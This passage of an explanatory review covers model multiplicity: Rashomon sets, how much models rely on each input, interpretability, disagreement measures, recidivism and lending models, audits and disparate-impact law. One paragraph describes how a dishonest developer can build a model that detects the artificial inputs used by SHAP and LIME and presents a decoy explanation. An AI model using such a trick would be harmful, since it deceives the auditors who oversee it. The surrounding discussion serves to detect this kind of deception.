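Model class reliance can change a lot with small changes to the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with 124 records from Monk 3, an artificial problem with a known rule set. The answer is "yes" if either input 5 equals 3 and input 4 equals 1, or input 5 is not 4 and input 2 is not 3, except that 5% of the answers are random errors. The researchers made 500 new datasets by *bootstrapping*, drawing records at random from the original and allowing repeats.

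The number of near-best models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, their reliance on input 2 ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so a model seemed able to perform well without it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so input 2 seemed necessary for good performance.

Donnelly and colleagues replace the range with a distribution, which they calculate as follows:

1. Draw a resample of the records and find its Rashomon set.
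2. Measure how much each model in the set relies on the input.
3. For each value k, calculate the share of models whose reliance is at most k.
4. Repeat this for many resamples and average the shares.

The method gives every resample the same weight, however many good models it has. Suppose 9 out of 10 good models rely on an input in one resample, and 2,000 out of 10,000 do in another. The method averages 90% and 20% to get 55%, whereas pooling all the models would give about 20%. In four simulated problems, the method correctly separated relevant from irrelevant inputs, and its intervals contained the true reliance in about 95% of tests.

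The researchers also applied it to 14,614 cells infected with HIV to find which genes help predict high levels of HIV RNA in a cell. The top result was LINC00486, a gene that no earlier work had linked to HIV. On average, 78.4% of the good decision trees had a positive reliance on it, but in 96.2% of the resamples, the range of reliance included zero.

The second figure means that in nearly every resample, at least one good tree gained nothing from the gene LINC00486. This contradicts Donnelly and colleagues, who treat the distribution as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. Most good trees do use it, which makes it a sensible candidate for experiments.

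The share of models that rely on an input is also not the probability that the intended constraint relies on it. In the warehouse, all of the 16 perfect functions except "person" rely on the floor to some extent. If the robot was meant to keep away from people, 94% of the perfect functions rely on something that its constraint ignores. The method's theoretical guarantee excludes such cases because it assumes that models with nearly the same loss as the true process also have nearly the same reliance, whereas the 16 functions have identical losses but different reliance.

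Larger samples help when explanations disagree because there are too few records. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) picked the three best-performing models for each of five datasets and retrained them on samples of increasing size. They compared the models using SHAP, a method that credits each input with its average effect on a prediction across different combinations of the other inputs. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 records and gradually converged as the samples grew. But even when three selected models agree, another equally accurate model could rely on different inputs.

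### When an important input is missing

All these measures cover only the inputs in the dataset. Suppose the warehouse robot avoids people when its load is heavy and avoids wet floors when the load is light, but nobody records the load. Its behaviour combines "person" and "wet", and no single function of the recorded inputs describes it fully.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIVERSE, a method for bounding an input's true importance in such cases. It treats the real process as a collection of *sub-models*, one for each value of the missing input. In the example, "person" is the sub-model for heavy loads and "wet" is the one for light loads.

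The analyst chooses a ceiling on how badly any sub-model can fit the recorded data as a whole. If the ceiling is right and the chosen class contains the sub-models, they must all be in the Rashomon set of models below that ceiling. The lowest and highest reliance in this set then give an interval for the true importance:

from (lowest reliance − τ − α) to (highest reliance + τ + α)

Here α allows for sampling error. The other margin, τ, allows for the possibility that a sub-model's reliance on an input differs among the records it applies to. The method also raises the ceiling slightly to allow for sampling error in the loss and for the penalty that search programs put on complex models.

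In tests on four partly artificial datasets, the intervals contained the true importance more than the intended 80% of the time. The researchers knew the correct ceiling and τ in those tests because they had built the hidden process. With real data, an analyst has to guess both and cannot tell from the recorded data whether the guesses are right.

Donnelly and colleagues applied UNIVERSE to the external risk estimate in the FICO data, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best small decision tree is right 71% of the time, and every near-best tree uses the score. If the ceiling admits trees that are right 68% of the time, the interval for the score's importance reaches zero, even with τ = 0. The researchers conclude that other, more understandable inputs could easily replace the score. That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation doesn't identify any such input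 and shows only that the data don't rule one out.

The finding that every near-best tree relies on the score also depends on the choice to use small trees. Rudin and colleagues' additive model barely relies on the score, with a reliance ratio of 1.01, and is right 73.8% of the time.

### Identical taxis with different rankings

The credit models differ on some applicants, so they would be expected to work differently. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for differences among models that behave identically. Their models are *policies*, which choose an action in every state. Each one drives a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

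Test drives cannot prove that two taxi policies behave identically, because new passengers appear at random places. So Gross and colleagues used a *model checker*, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and calculates the probability of each outcome. They found that 82 of the 100 policies behaved identically and were certain to complete all five jobs. The other 18 policies fell into nine groups, and none of the 18 was certain to finish.

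The researchers then ranked the ten inputs by *saliency*, which measures how strongly a small change in an input affects the network's output. Identical taxis had different rankings. Fuel ranked second in some and third in others, while the taxi's y-coordinate ranked second, third or fourth.

In the published table, 21 policies share their ranking with at least one other policy, and there are nine different rankings among them. All nine put the same four inputs at the top: whether the episode is over, the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates. These 21 policies therefore differ less than the number of rankings suggests. The top input is always whether the episode is over, which presumably doesn't change while the taxi still has work to do, so the networks may be very sensitive to a change that never happens in practice.

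Gross and colleagues next took five policies from the identical group and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
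| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At seven jobs, one taxi always succeeds and two always fail, although their behavior over five jobs was indistinguishable. The model checker had compared them only in states reachable in the original five-job task.

Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the policies' internal differences. In a broad sense this must be true, since the networks differ in nothing else. But the experiment doesn't show that the divergence is related to the saliency rankings. That would require checking whether policies with the same ranking diverge less than those with different rankings, and the researchers report no such comparison. The networks may simply extrapolate differently to states they never saw in training.

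The *permissive policy* in the last row of the table allows any action that at least one of the five policies would choose in a given state. The model checker analyses the new environment, with its extra jobs, and finds the best way to choose among the allowed actions, so the 100% success rate is for that best way of choosing. A taxi that chose among the same actions in some other way might still run out of fuel.

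The permissive policy reduces the number of states to examine from 72,064 to 6,209, but someone still has to notice that the task has changed and supply an accurate model of the new task.

### Can looking inside a network settle the matter?

Saliency describes how a network responds to its inputs, while *mechanistic interpretability* aims to find the algorithm that its internal parts carry out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether mechanistic interpretability can identify one correct explanation, using networks small enough to search for explanations exhaustively, or nearly so.

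One of their networks computes XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is "yes" and that they are not both "yes". Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answers "yes" if either holds. A mechanistic explanation has to state which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

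Researchers search for such explanations in two ways:

- **Location first.** They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons as logical steps.
- **Algorithm first.** They propose an algorithm and look for neurons that track its intermediate values. To test a match, they change a value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the neurons, and check that both give the same output.

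Méloux and colleagues used two methods to look for explanations of an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. When they located circuits first and then interpreted them, they found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in total. When they started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for them, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

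Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

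These counts probably exaggerate the real disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. A network may contain two working copies of an algorithm, in which case both explanations are correct. Perfect matches for two different algorithms are stronger evidence of real disagreement.

Unlike "wet" and "person", the XOR algorithms give the same answer for every possible pair of inputs, so choosing the wrong one would not lead to a wrong decision about a new case. The choice still matters to someone who wants to edit the network or predict what happens if part of it fails.

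The networks are tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that larger systems might behave differently. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the final layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, though that network is still much smaller and simpler than a modern language model.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier exchange about a method that matches algorithms to neurons. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing a network's activity can switch on normally dormant pathways, producing an explanation that misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such an explanation can still help people predict and control the network. This is a good defence if the aim is to steer the network rather than to find out which rule it follows.

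In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any part of the network out of the explanation, but they don't show that such tests would leave only one candidate.

### Explanations in plain language

Written principles can have the same problem. Developers of AI systems often collect pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair a person preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task of turning such a record into a *constitution*, a short list of principles in ordinary language. A language model that follows the list should reproduce as many of the original preferences as possible. The share it reproduces is called the list's *agreement*.

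The paper's algorithm first has a language model propose principles. The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests these against the recorded preferences and filters them by the results.

More than one list can be the best under this definition. Suppose the preferred answer in every recorded pair is both shorter and more polite. "Prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the more polite answer" then both reach 100% agreement, although they conflict when one answer is short and rude and the other is long and polite. Two lists that tie at less than 100% agreement can differ even on the recorded pairs.

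Keeping one principle from each group adds another arbitrary choice, because principles with similar wording may lead to different results in new cases. The language model's biases can also fill gaps in the list. If the model already tends to choose polite answers, a vague principle such as "choose the better answer" could score well without describing what people wanted. High agreement shows that a list and a particular model can together reproduce the record, but not that people had those principles in mind.

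### When is disagreement between explanations a problem?

With so many explanations for the same behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that none of them can be trusted. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations often should differ, and propose three principles for judging them:

- **Local contextualisation.** An explanation should depend on the case. A model may reject one loan because of debt and another because of missed payments.
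- **Model relativism.** An explanation should depend on the model. If two models reach similar predictions in different ways, their explanations should show the difference.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** An explanation of a realistic case should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones. The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.

Many existing tests compare an explanation with a supposedly true one, which can hide differences between models. Rawal and colleagues give the example of two linear models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Six common tests use only the signs and order of the weights, so the same explanation would get a perfect score for both models.

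The third principle guards against deception. SHAP and another popular method, LIME, test a model on artificially altered cases. A dishonest developer can build a model that uses race for real people but switches to a harmless input when it detects an artificial case. SHAP or LIME will then attribute the model's decisions mainly to the harmless input.

Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, uses only real records. For each case, it finds the records that are most similar on just the inputs the explanation ranks highest. It then predicts the model's answer for that case from the model's answers for those records. The explanation scores well if these predictions are usually right. In one deceptive COMPAS model, the correct explanation (race) scored 0.968 and the decoy scored 0.761.

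AXE identified the correct explanation in all ten of the researchers' tests. Another measure, which changes the supposedly important inputs, failed in three, and one that changes the supposedly unimportant inputs failed in seven.

But AXE cannot distinguish "wet" from "person". In the warehouse record, a person is present in exactly the aisles that are wet, so if the robot follows "wet", the false explanation "person" predicts all its recorded answers and gets a perfect score. AXE uses only the records and the model's answers to them, so any two models with the same recorded answers get the same score for any given explanation. For the same reason, AXE could not help match the 82 identical taxis to their rankings if it used only states from the five-job task.

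For such models, the second and third principles conflict. Ignoring artificial cases prevents deception, but it also discards the only cases in which the models differ. A wet, empty aisle is realistic and missing from the record only by chance, but AXE cannot distinguish such a situation from an impossible one.

Whether disagreement discredits an explanation depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. Rawal and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient was diabetic. The patient's body mass index counted against that prediction according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to LIME. Both methods were explaining the same prediction, so a reader who takes both results as the direction of the same effect will be misled by at least one. This is a fair reason to distrust the methods, or at least the way people usually read them.

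The credit models, by contrast, differ in what they use: logistic regression relies on the share of credit in use, while the additive model does not. Their explanations can therefore differ and both be correct, and forcing them to agree would make at least one false. It would be a mistake, though, to treat either explanation as an account of why people default.

In the warehouse, too, an auditor who can run the robot's software can shuffle its inputs and measure what the robot relies on, at least in the situations the shuffling creates. An auditor who has only the log must first fit a rule to it, and the same calculation then measures what that rule relies on. If the rule is "wet", the auditor will correctly report that the rule depends entirely on the floor, even if the robot was avoiding people.

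## How is disagreement among good models measured and reported?

Good models can rely on different inputs and still give everyone the same answer. Disagreement matters most to a person applying for parole or a loan when another, equally accurate model would have decided their case differently. Researchers measure this kind of disagreement in several ways.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced two common measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both compare a reference model h₀, usually the most accurate one, with the other models in the Rashomon set.

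*Ambiguity* is the share of cases in which at least one of these models gives a different answer from h₀. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that could change if a single one of them replaced h₀. For n cases:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity, because it must use the same competing model for every case, while ambiguity can use a different one for each.

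Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 records in four groups of 25, where a linear classifier can get at most three groups right. The four best classifiers each misclassify a different group. Any two of them disagree on two groups, so discrepancy is 50%. In every group, one classifier's prediction differs from that of the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

Later papers sometimes describe the measures differently. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) describes discrepancy as an upper bound on how many predictions can change, and ambiguity as the number that change under one particular choice of model. That would make ambiguity the smaller figure, but the same paper quotes a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% for COMPAS.

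Those COMPAS figures come from Marx and colleagues, who used linear classifiers and a tolerance of one percentage point. For each person, they searched for the most accurate classifier that gives the opposite prediction, and counted the person as ambiguous if that classifier's error was within the tolerance. The 29% that Mata and colleagues found for rule lists also measures ambiguity at the same tolerance, but the two teams prepared the data differently.

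Marx and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, fitting 1,100 classifiers by varying the settings of a standard program. They found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Because this kind of search is incomplete, it can miss some of the disagreement.

### Which situations count?

In the warehouse, with "wet" as the reference rule, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 0 on the four demonstrated situations, because all 16 perfect functions agree there. Across all eight possible situations, both are 50%, because at least one function differs from "wet" on each of the four unseen situations, and "person" differs from it on all four.

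The original definitions count conflicts only on the training data, so "wet" and "person" don't show predictive multiplicity under them. This is reasonable if future cases will resemble the training data, but measuring conflicts only on demonstrations can miss the disagreement that matters to someone trying to recover a constraint.

More recent definitions are more flexible. *Data as a Lever* uses the training data to decide which models are good and separate test data to measure how much they disagree. This would not help in the warehouse if the test data came from the same record, because they would contain the same four situations. The observer has to add the missing situations by hand and decide how much weight to give each one. The 50% figure comes from counting all eight situations as equally common. If only one visit in 100 involves a wet, empty aisle or a dry, occupied one, ambiguity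 falls to 1% of visits, although those may be the visits when somebody gets hurt.

Discrepancy can also depend on the choice of reference. Suppose only "wet", "wet and person" and "wet or person" remain. Discrepancy on the eight situations is 25% if the reference is "wet", but 50% if it is "wet and person". Ambiguity is 50% in both cases, because whenever the candidates are not unanimous, at least one disagrees with the reference.

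### Models that give probabilities

Many models estimate a risk instead of answering yes or no. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, define the *viable prediction range* as the lowest and highest risk that any good model gives to one case. It shows how much a person's score could change if the developer picked another good model. In one of their examples, two models give identical yes-or-no answers and have nearly equal loss, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%.

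Watson-Daniels and colleagues also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to probabilities by counting a conflict only when the risk changes by at least a chosen amount. On an apnea dataset, with a tolerance of 1% and a minimum change of 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 95.8% and discrepancy only 1.2%. Either figure alone would be very misleading. Nearly everyone's score could change by at least 20 points, but no single replacement model would change more than 1.2% of people's scores that much, so it takes roughly 80 different models to produce that ambiguity.

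Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure how many different answers the good models effectively give in one case. *Rashomon capacity* is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities. It equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some good model is certain of it. The formula is

capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σ w(h) × D(h(x) ‖ q)

Here h(x) is the set of probabilities that model h gives for the case, and w is a set of weights on the models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits, and q is the compromise prediction closest to the models under those weights. C is the models' weighted average distance from q, using the weights that make this distance largest.

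If two models estimate a risk at 49% and 51%, the capacity is about 1.0002. A cutoff of 50% turns these nearly identical estimates into opposite answers, which have a capacity of 2. Estimates of 9.3% and 40% have a capacity of only about 1.07. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the measure can look small even when scores vary a lot, so most readers will probably find the viable prediction range easier to interpret. They recommend measuring both scores and final decisions, and publishing the results in model cards, which are short documents describing a model's performance and intended use.

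In each disputed warehouse situation, the probability of staying out ranges from 0 to 1 across the good models, and the capacity is 2. In the demonstrated situations, the good models all give the same probability, and the capacity is 1.

### Predictions about people leaving prison

All four measures depend on extremes, so one disagreeing model in a thousand can affect them as much as 500 would. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) also measures how common disagreement is, using *self-consistency*, the probability that two randomly chosen models from a set give a person the same answer.

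One study examined RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. The dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. The outcome is whether the person committed a new crime within five years and returned to prison for it. The researchers trained models on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

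Each model adds up whole-number points and predicts reoffending if the total passes a threshold. The researchers required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score. They started from ten initial models and searched for alternatives whose loss was within one percentage point of the initial model's and whose error rates differed least between demographic groups. The search produced 78 models.

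On average, two models from this pool agreed on 91% of people. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the 1,881 people. For the remaining 560 or so, the prediction depended on the choice of model, and two random models disagreed about 30% of the time, as they would if the models split about 64 to 14. Most of the disputed cases were close to the threshold.

The models agreed even though their points differed considerably. Under Singh and Castillo's worst-case formula, average agreement among 78 models that are each wrong about a third of people could be as low as 55%. Agreement was much higher here because the models tended to make mistakes about the same people.

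Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity had a limited effect on predictions, and contrast it with the severe disagreement others have found on COMPAS. The comparison is not quite fair, because Marx and colleagues' 44% came from a search designed to find a dissenting model for each person, while the 78 models came from searches that stopped at a time limit and kept only models with similar error rates across groups. The incomplete search on COMPAS found an ambiguity of 10%, compared with about 30% for the RisCanvi pool. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not test whether some other good model could change a given person's prediction, so the true share of disputed cases may be higher.

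One proposal is to give each person the lowest score from any model in the pool. On the test data, the share of people wrongly flagged among those who did not reoffend fell from 43.0% with the initial models to 27.8%, but the share missed among those who did reoffend rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. That is about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more missed reoffenders. Some of the change may come from the search for fairer models rather than from using the lowest score.

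### A dashboard for automated machine learning

Automated machine-learning packages train many models and usually recommend only the best. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) introduce ARSA ML, a program that also analyses the near-best models. They used it to compare two packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They defined good models using six performance measures and seven tolerances, from 1% to 25% of the best score.

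When the researchers judged models by AUC, a larger share of AutoGluon's models were near-best, but their predictions mostly agreed. H2O's near-best models had higher ambiguity and discrepancy and wider prediction ranges at every tolerance. The sizes of the two sets are hard to compare because memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models. The limit probably doesn't explain H2O's greater disagreement, because removing models from a set can never increase any of the four measures, as Ganesh and colleagues note in their review.

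Woźnica and colleagues also measured how easily someone could choose a model for its convenient explanation. They found the input that ranks among the k most important in the largest share of good models, then subtracted that share from 1. A score of 0.6 means that this input is in the top k of only 40% of the models. H2O scored higher than the other package, but the researchers calculated importance differently for the two, which may account for part of the gap. They also say that a score of 0 leaves no room for manipulation, which is too strong because every loan model might have income among its top three inputs while the other two vary freely.

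The user chooses a dataset, a performance measure and a tolerance on the program's dashboard, which then lists the qualifying models and their share of all trained models. Charts show ambiguity, discrepancy, the spread of prediction ranges and Rashomon capacities, and a heatmap shows which inputs are most important in each model. A separate preview plots the size of the qualifying set against the tolerance, so the user can see whether a small change in tolerance would admit many more models.

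This is much more informative than a single recommended model, but it covers only the models the package trained and kept, and the cases in the dataset. If the warehouse record were the dataset, the dashboard would show no ambiguity. The heatmap might still give a warning if the package happened to train both a "wet" model and a "person" model.

### What should a report contain?

A figure for ambiguity or discrepancy is hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst obtained it. A useful report on the warehouse could fit in a short table:

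| Item | Warehouse |
|---|---|
| Class of models searched | All 256 functions of wet floor, person and night shift |
| Loss and tolerance | Share of wrong answers on four demonstrations; tolerance 0 |
| Search | Exhaustive |
| Remaining candidates | 16, all different functions |
| Where they agree | Enter dry, empty aisles; stay out of wet, occupied ones |
| What divides them | Wet, empty aisles and dry, occupied aisles, by day and by night |
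| Disagreement with "wet" | Ambiguity and discrepancy both 0 on the demonstrations and 50% on all eight situations |

The last two rows are probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust the robot. A manager can tell what could go wrong from knowing that the candidates disagree about dry aisles with a person in them, but not from knowing that sixteen candidates remain.

If the search for models was not exhaustive, the report should say how the analyst found them and describe the disagreement as a minimum. A small set of models can still give a good overall estimate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets closely matched the ambiguity of about two million decision trees, provided the models in them varied in both training data and parameters. But a small set may lack the one model that would change a particular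 person's prediction.

A report doesn't have to list every candidate model. On COMPAS, Hsu and Calmon reproduced most of the variation in scores among 163 models with 10 of them. Results for separate groups are also worth including, because an overall figure doesn't show differences between them. Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity in predictions of violent reoffending was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

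### Publishing every defensible analysis

Psychologists faced a similar problem before most of these measures existed. Before analysing an experiment, researchers must decide which participants to exclude and how to code their answers, and several options are often reasonable. Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious* that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers list the reasonable options, run the analysis for every combination and publish all the results. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 analyses.

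*One Model Many Scores* (2023) applies the idea to machine learning, covering decisions about how to build and evaluate a model. The aim is to stop developers from picking whichever combination of these decisions makes a model look fair, and to identify which decisions affect its fairness most.

A multiverse analysis varies the decisions made before and after fitting, which many studies of Rashomon sets hold fixed. But it usually keeps only one fitted model per combination of decisions, so a program that always breaks ties the same way can make a result look robust when it isn't. Finding the Rashomon set for each combination would avoid this but take much more computation.

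The main objection to all these reports is that the analyst still chooses the tolerance and the class of models, and so can make disagreement look small or large. Multiverse analyses have the same weakness. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or leave out options, and proposes asking a wider group to suggest them.

A partial answer is to vary these choices as well and publish the results. Marx and colleagues plot ambiguity and discrepancy for every tolerance, so readers don't have to accept one chosen in advance. The same can be done for the warehouse, again with "wet" as the reference:

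| Class of models | Tolerance | Candidates | Ambiguity, four demonstrations | Ambiguity, all eight situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions of the three inputs | 0 | 16 | 0% | 50% |
| All functions of the three inputs | 0.25 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Rules that only require features to be present | 0 | 9 | 0% | 50% |
| Rules that only require features to be present | 0.25 | 17 | 50% | 75% |
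| Functions of floor and person only | 0 or 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Functions of floor only | 0 or 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

In every class that includes both "wet" and "person", the models disagree on at least half of the eight situations. The disagreement disappears only if the analyst assumes that people are irrelevant to the constraint. A reader who sees the whole table can judge whether that assumption is reasonable. The table cannot reveal an input missing from every row, such as the weight of the robot's load.

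## What can an audit establish when many models would pass it?

Measures of disagreement describe a whole set of good models, but an auditor usually has to judge one system that is already in use. It is easy to confuse three questions about such a system:

- Do its outputs meet a given standard on the cases tested?
- Does it follow the rule that its developer gives for those outputs?
- Could the developer have used an equally accurate model that does less harm?

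The answers depend on what the auditor can see.

| Question | Outputs alone | Access to the model | Record of how the developer chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the outputs meet the standard? | Yes or no, for the tested cases | Also for new cases that the auditor makes up | Whether the developer tuned the model on the test cases |
| Is the stated rule the real one? | Can disprove it, but rarely confirm it | Can confirm it if the auditor can test every input or read the rule | What the developer intended, which may differ from what the system does |
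| Was a less harmful model available? | Only with more data about people and outcomes | How much harm the current model does, for comparison | Which alternatives the developer tried, and why it rejected them |

Checking outputs against a standard is the easiest task. If 3,000 randomly chosen visits by a warehouse robot include no violations, an auditor can be 95% confident that the robot breaks the standard on fewer than 0.1% of such visits. This figure does not apply to aisles unlike those in the sample.

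Suppose the developer also says that the robot keeps away from people. One record of it entering a dry, occupied aisle would disprove this. The four recorded situations cannot confirm it, because a rule based on "wet" fits them equally well. An auditor with access to the software can try all eight situations and learn exactly which function of the three inputs the robot computes. This soon becomes impossible with more inputs. A credit model with 147 yes-or-no inputs has about 10⁴⁴ possible combinations, so the auditor has to read the rule or prove something about it.

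It is harder for an audit to show that a less harmful model was available, because a log of one model's decisions doesn't cover the other models the developer could have used. The two COMPAS rule sets had racial disparities of 19 and 9 points, so the choice of model can make a large difference. An auditor with the right data can search for alternatives independently, but only the developer's records show whether the developer looked for any. A party with a stake in the outcome can also pick whichever good model suits its interests, so auditors ask for records of how the model was selected.

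### Is there a duty to look for a better model?

In the United States, *disparate impact* law covers policies that don't mention race or sex but still give some groups less access to jobs, housing or credit. The person suing must first show that the policy creates a disparity. The company must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the company can lose if another policy would meet the same need with less disparity.

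*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that model multiplicity makes this last step much more important. Companies often defend a model by saying it is the most accurate one and any change would make it less accurate. That defence fails if many models are equally accurate. The paper concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally good but less discriminatory one almost always exists, and that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look for it.

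Black and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty to search before using a model for employment, housing or credit. A company defending its model in court would have to show that it had made a reasonable search, and new regulations would require such searches during development. The duty would fall on companies because they already train and compare many models, while a rejected applicant usually lacks the data and money to do so. No court had ruled on the question when Black and colleagues wrote.

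An equally accurate model with a lower disparity does not always exist. In any finite class of equally accurate models, at least one has the lowest disparity, and a company already using it cannot find a less discriminatory one in that class. The existence of many good models also doesn't guarantee that any of them reduces the disparity by a worthwhile amount. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) argues that no purely numerical definition can settle what counts as a less discriminatory algorithm, so the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

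Courts have given little guidance on what is reasonable. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that lending cases rarely reach the third step and that regulators usually settle before anyone examines the alternatives.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had previously urged lenders to search for less discriminatory models. On April 22, 2026, it published a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the agency had never taken this position in the Act's nearly 50 years and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

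Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29. It was the second lawsuit over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

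The rule interprets only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage lender still has a legal reason to search. Whether a credit card company has one under federal law now depends largely on how courts read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on documentation. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to record the main design choices and the reasons for them. This would give an auditor part of the record of how a model was selected, but the Act does not expressly require developers to search for a less discriminatory one. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing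 them.

### Searching for a less discriminatory lending model

Gillis and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. They start with the lender's current model and look for the model f with the smallest disparity Δ(f) between groups:

minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of applicants refused among those who would repay. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share approved among those who would default. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the increases the auditor will allow. Limiting both rates is stricter than limiting total errors. A lender usually loses more from a default than it gains from a repaid loan, so a model with the same accuracy but more defaults could be much less profitable.

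The researchers solve the problem for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. Their solver uses branch and bound, the same general approach as the search for rule sets. It tracks the lowest disparity found so far and a lower limit on the disparity any linear model could achieve. If the two are equal, no linear model has a lower disparity on that data.

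The search can end in *discovery*, by producing a better model, or in *refutation*, by proving that no linear model with the same inputs gives a worthwhile improvement. A refutation doesn't rule out a better decision tree, or a better linear model with different inputs.

An auditor can run this search without seeing the lender's model. The auditor needs only the model's two error rates and a dataset with applicants' details, their group and whether they repaid. Such data may be hard to get, since many lenders don't record applicants' race or sex, and nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

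Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two kinds of current model and three sets of lending conditions. In every audit they found a model with lower disparity than the current one, and in 14 the solver proved that it had reached the minimum. On new data, the models they found still had lower disparity in 15 of the 18 audits.

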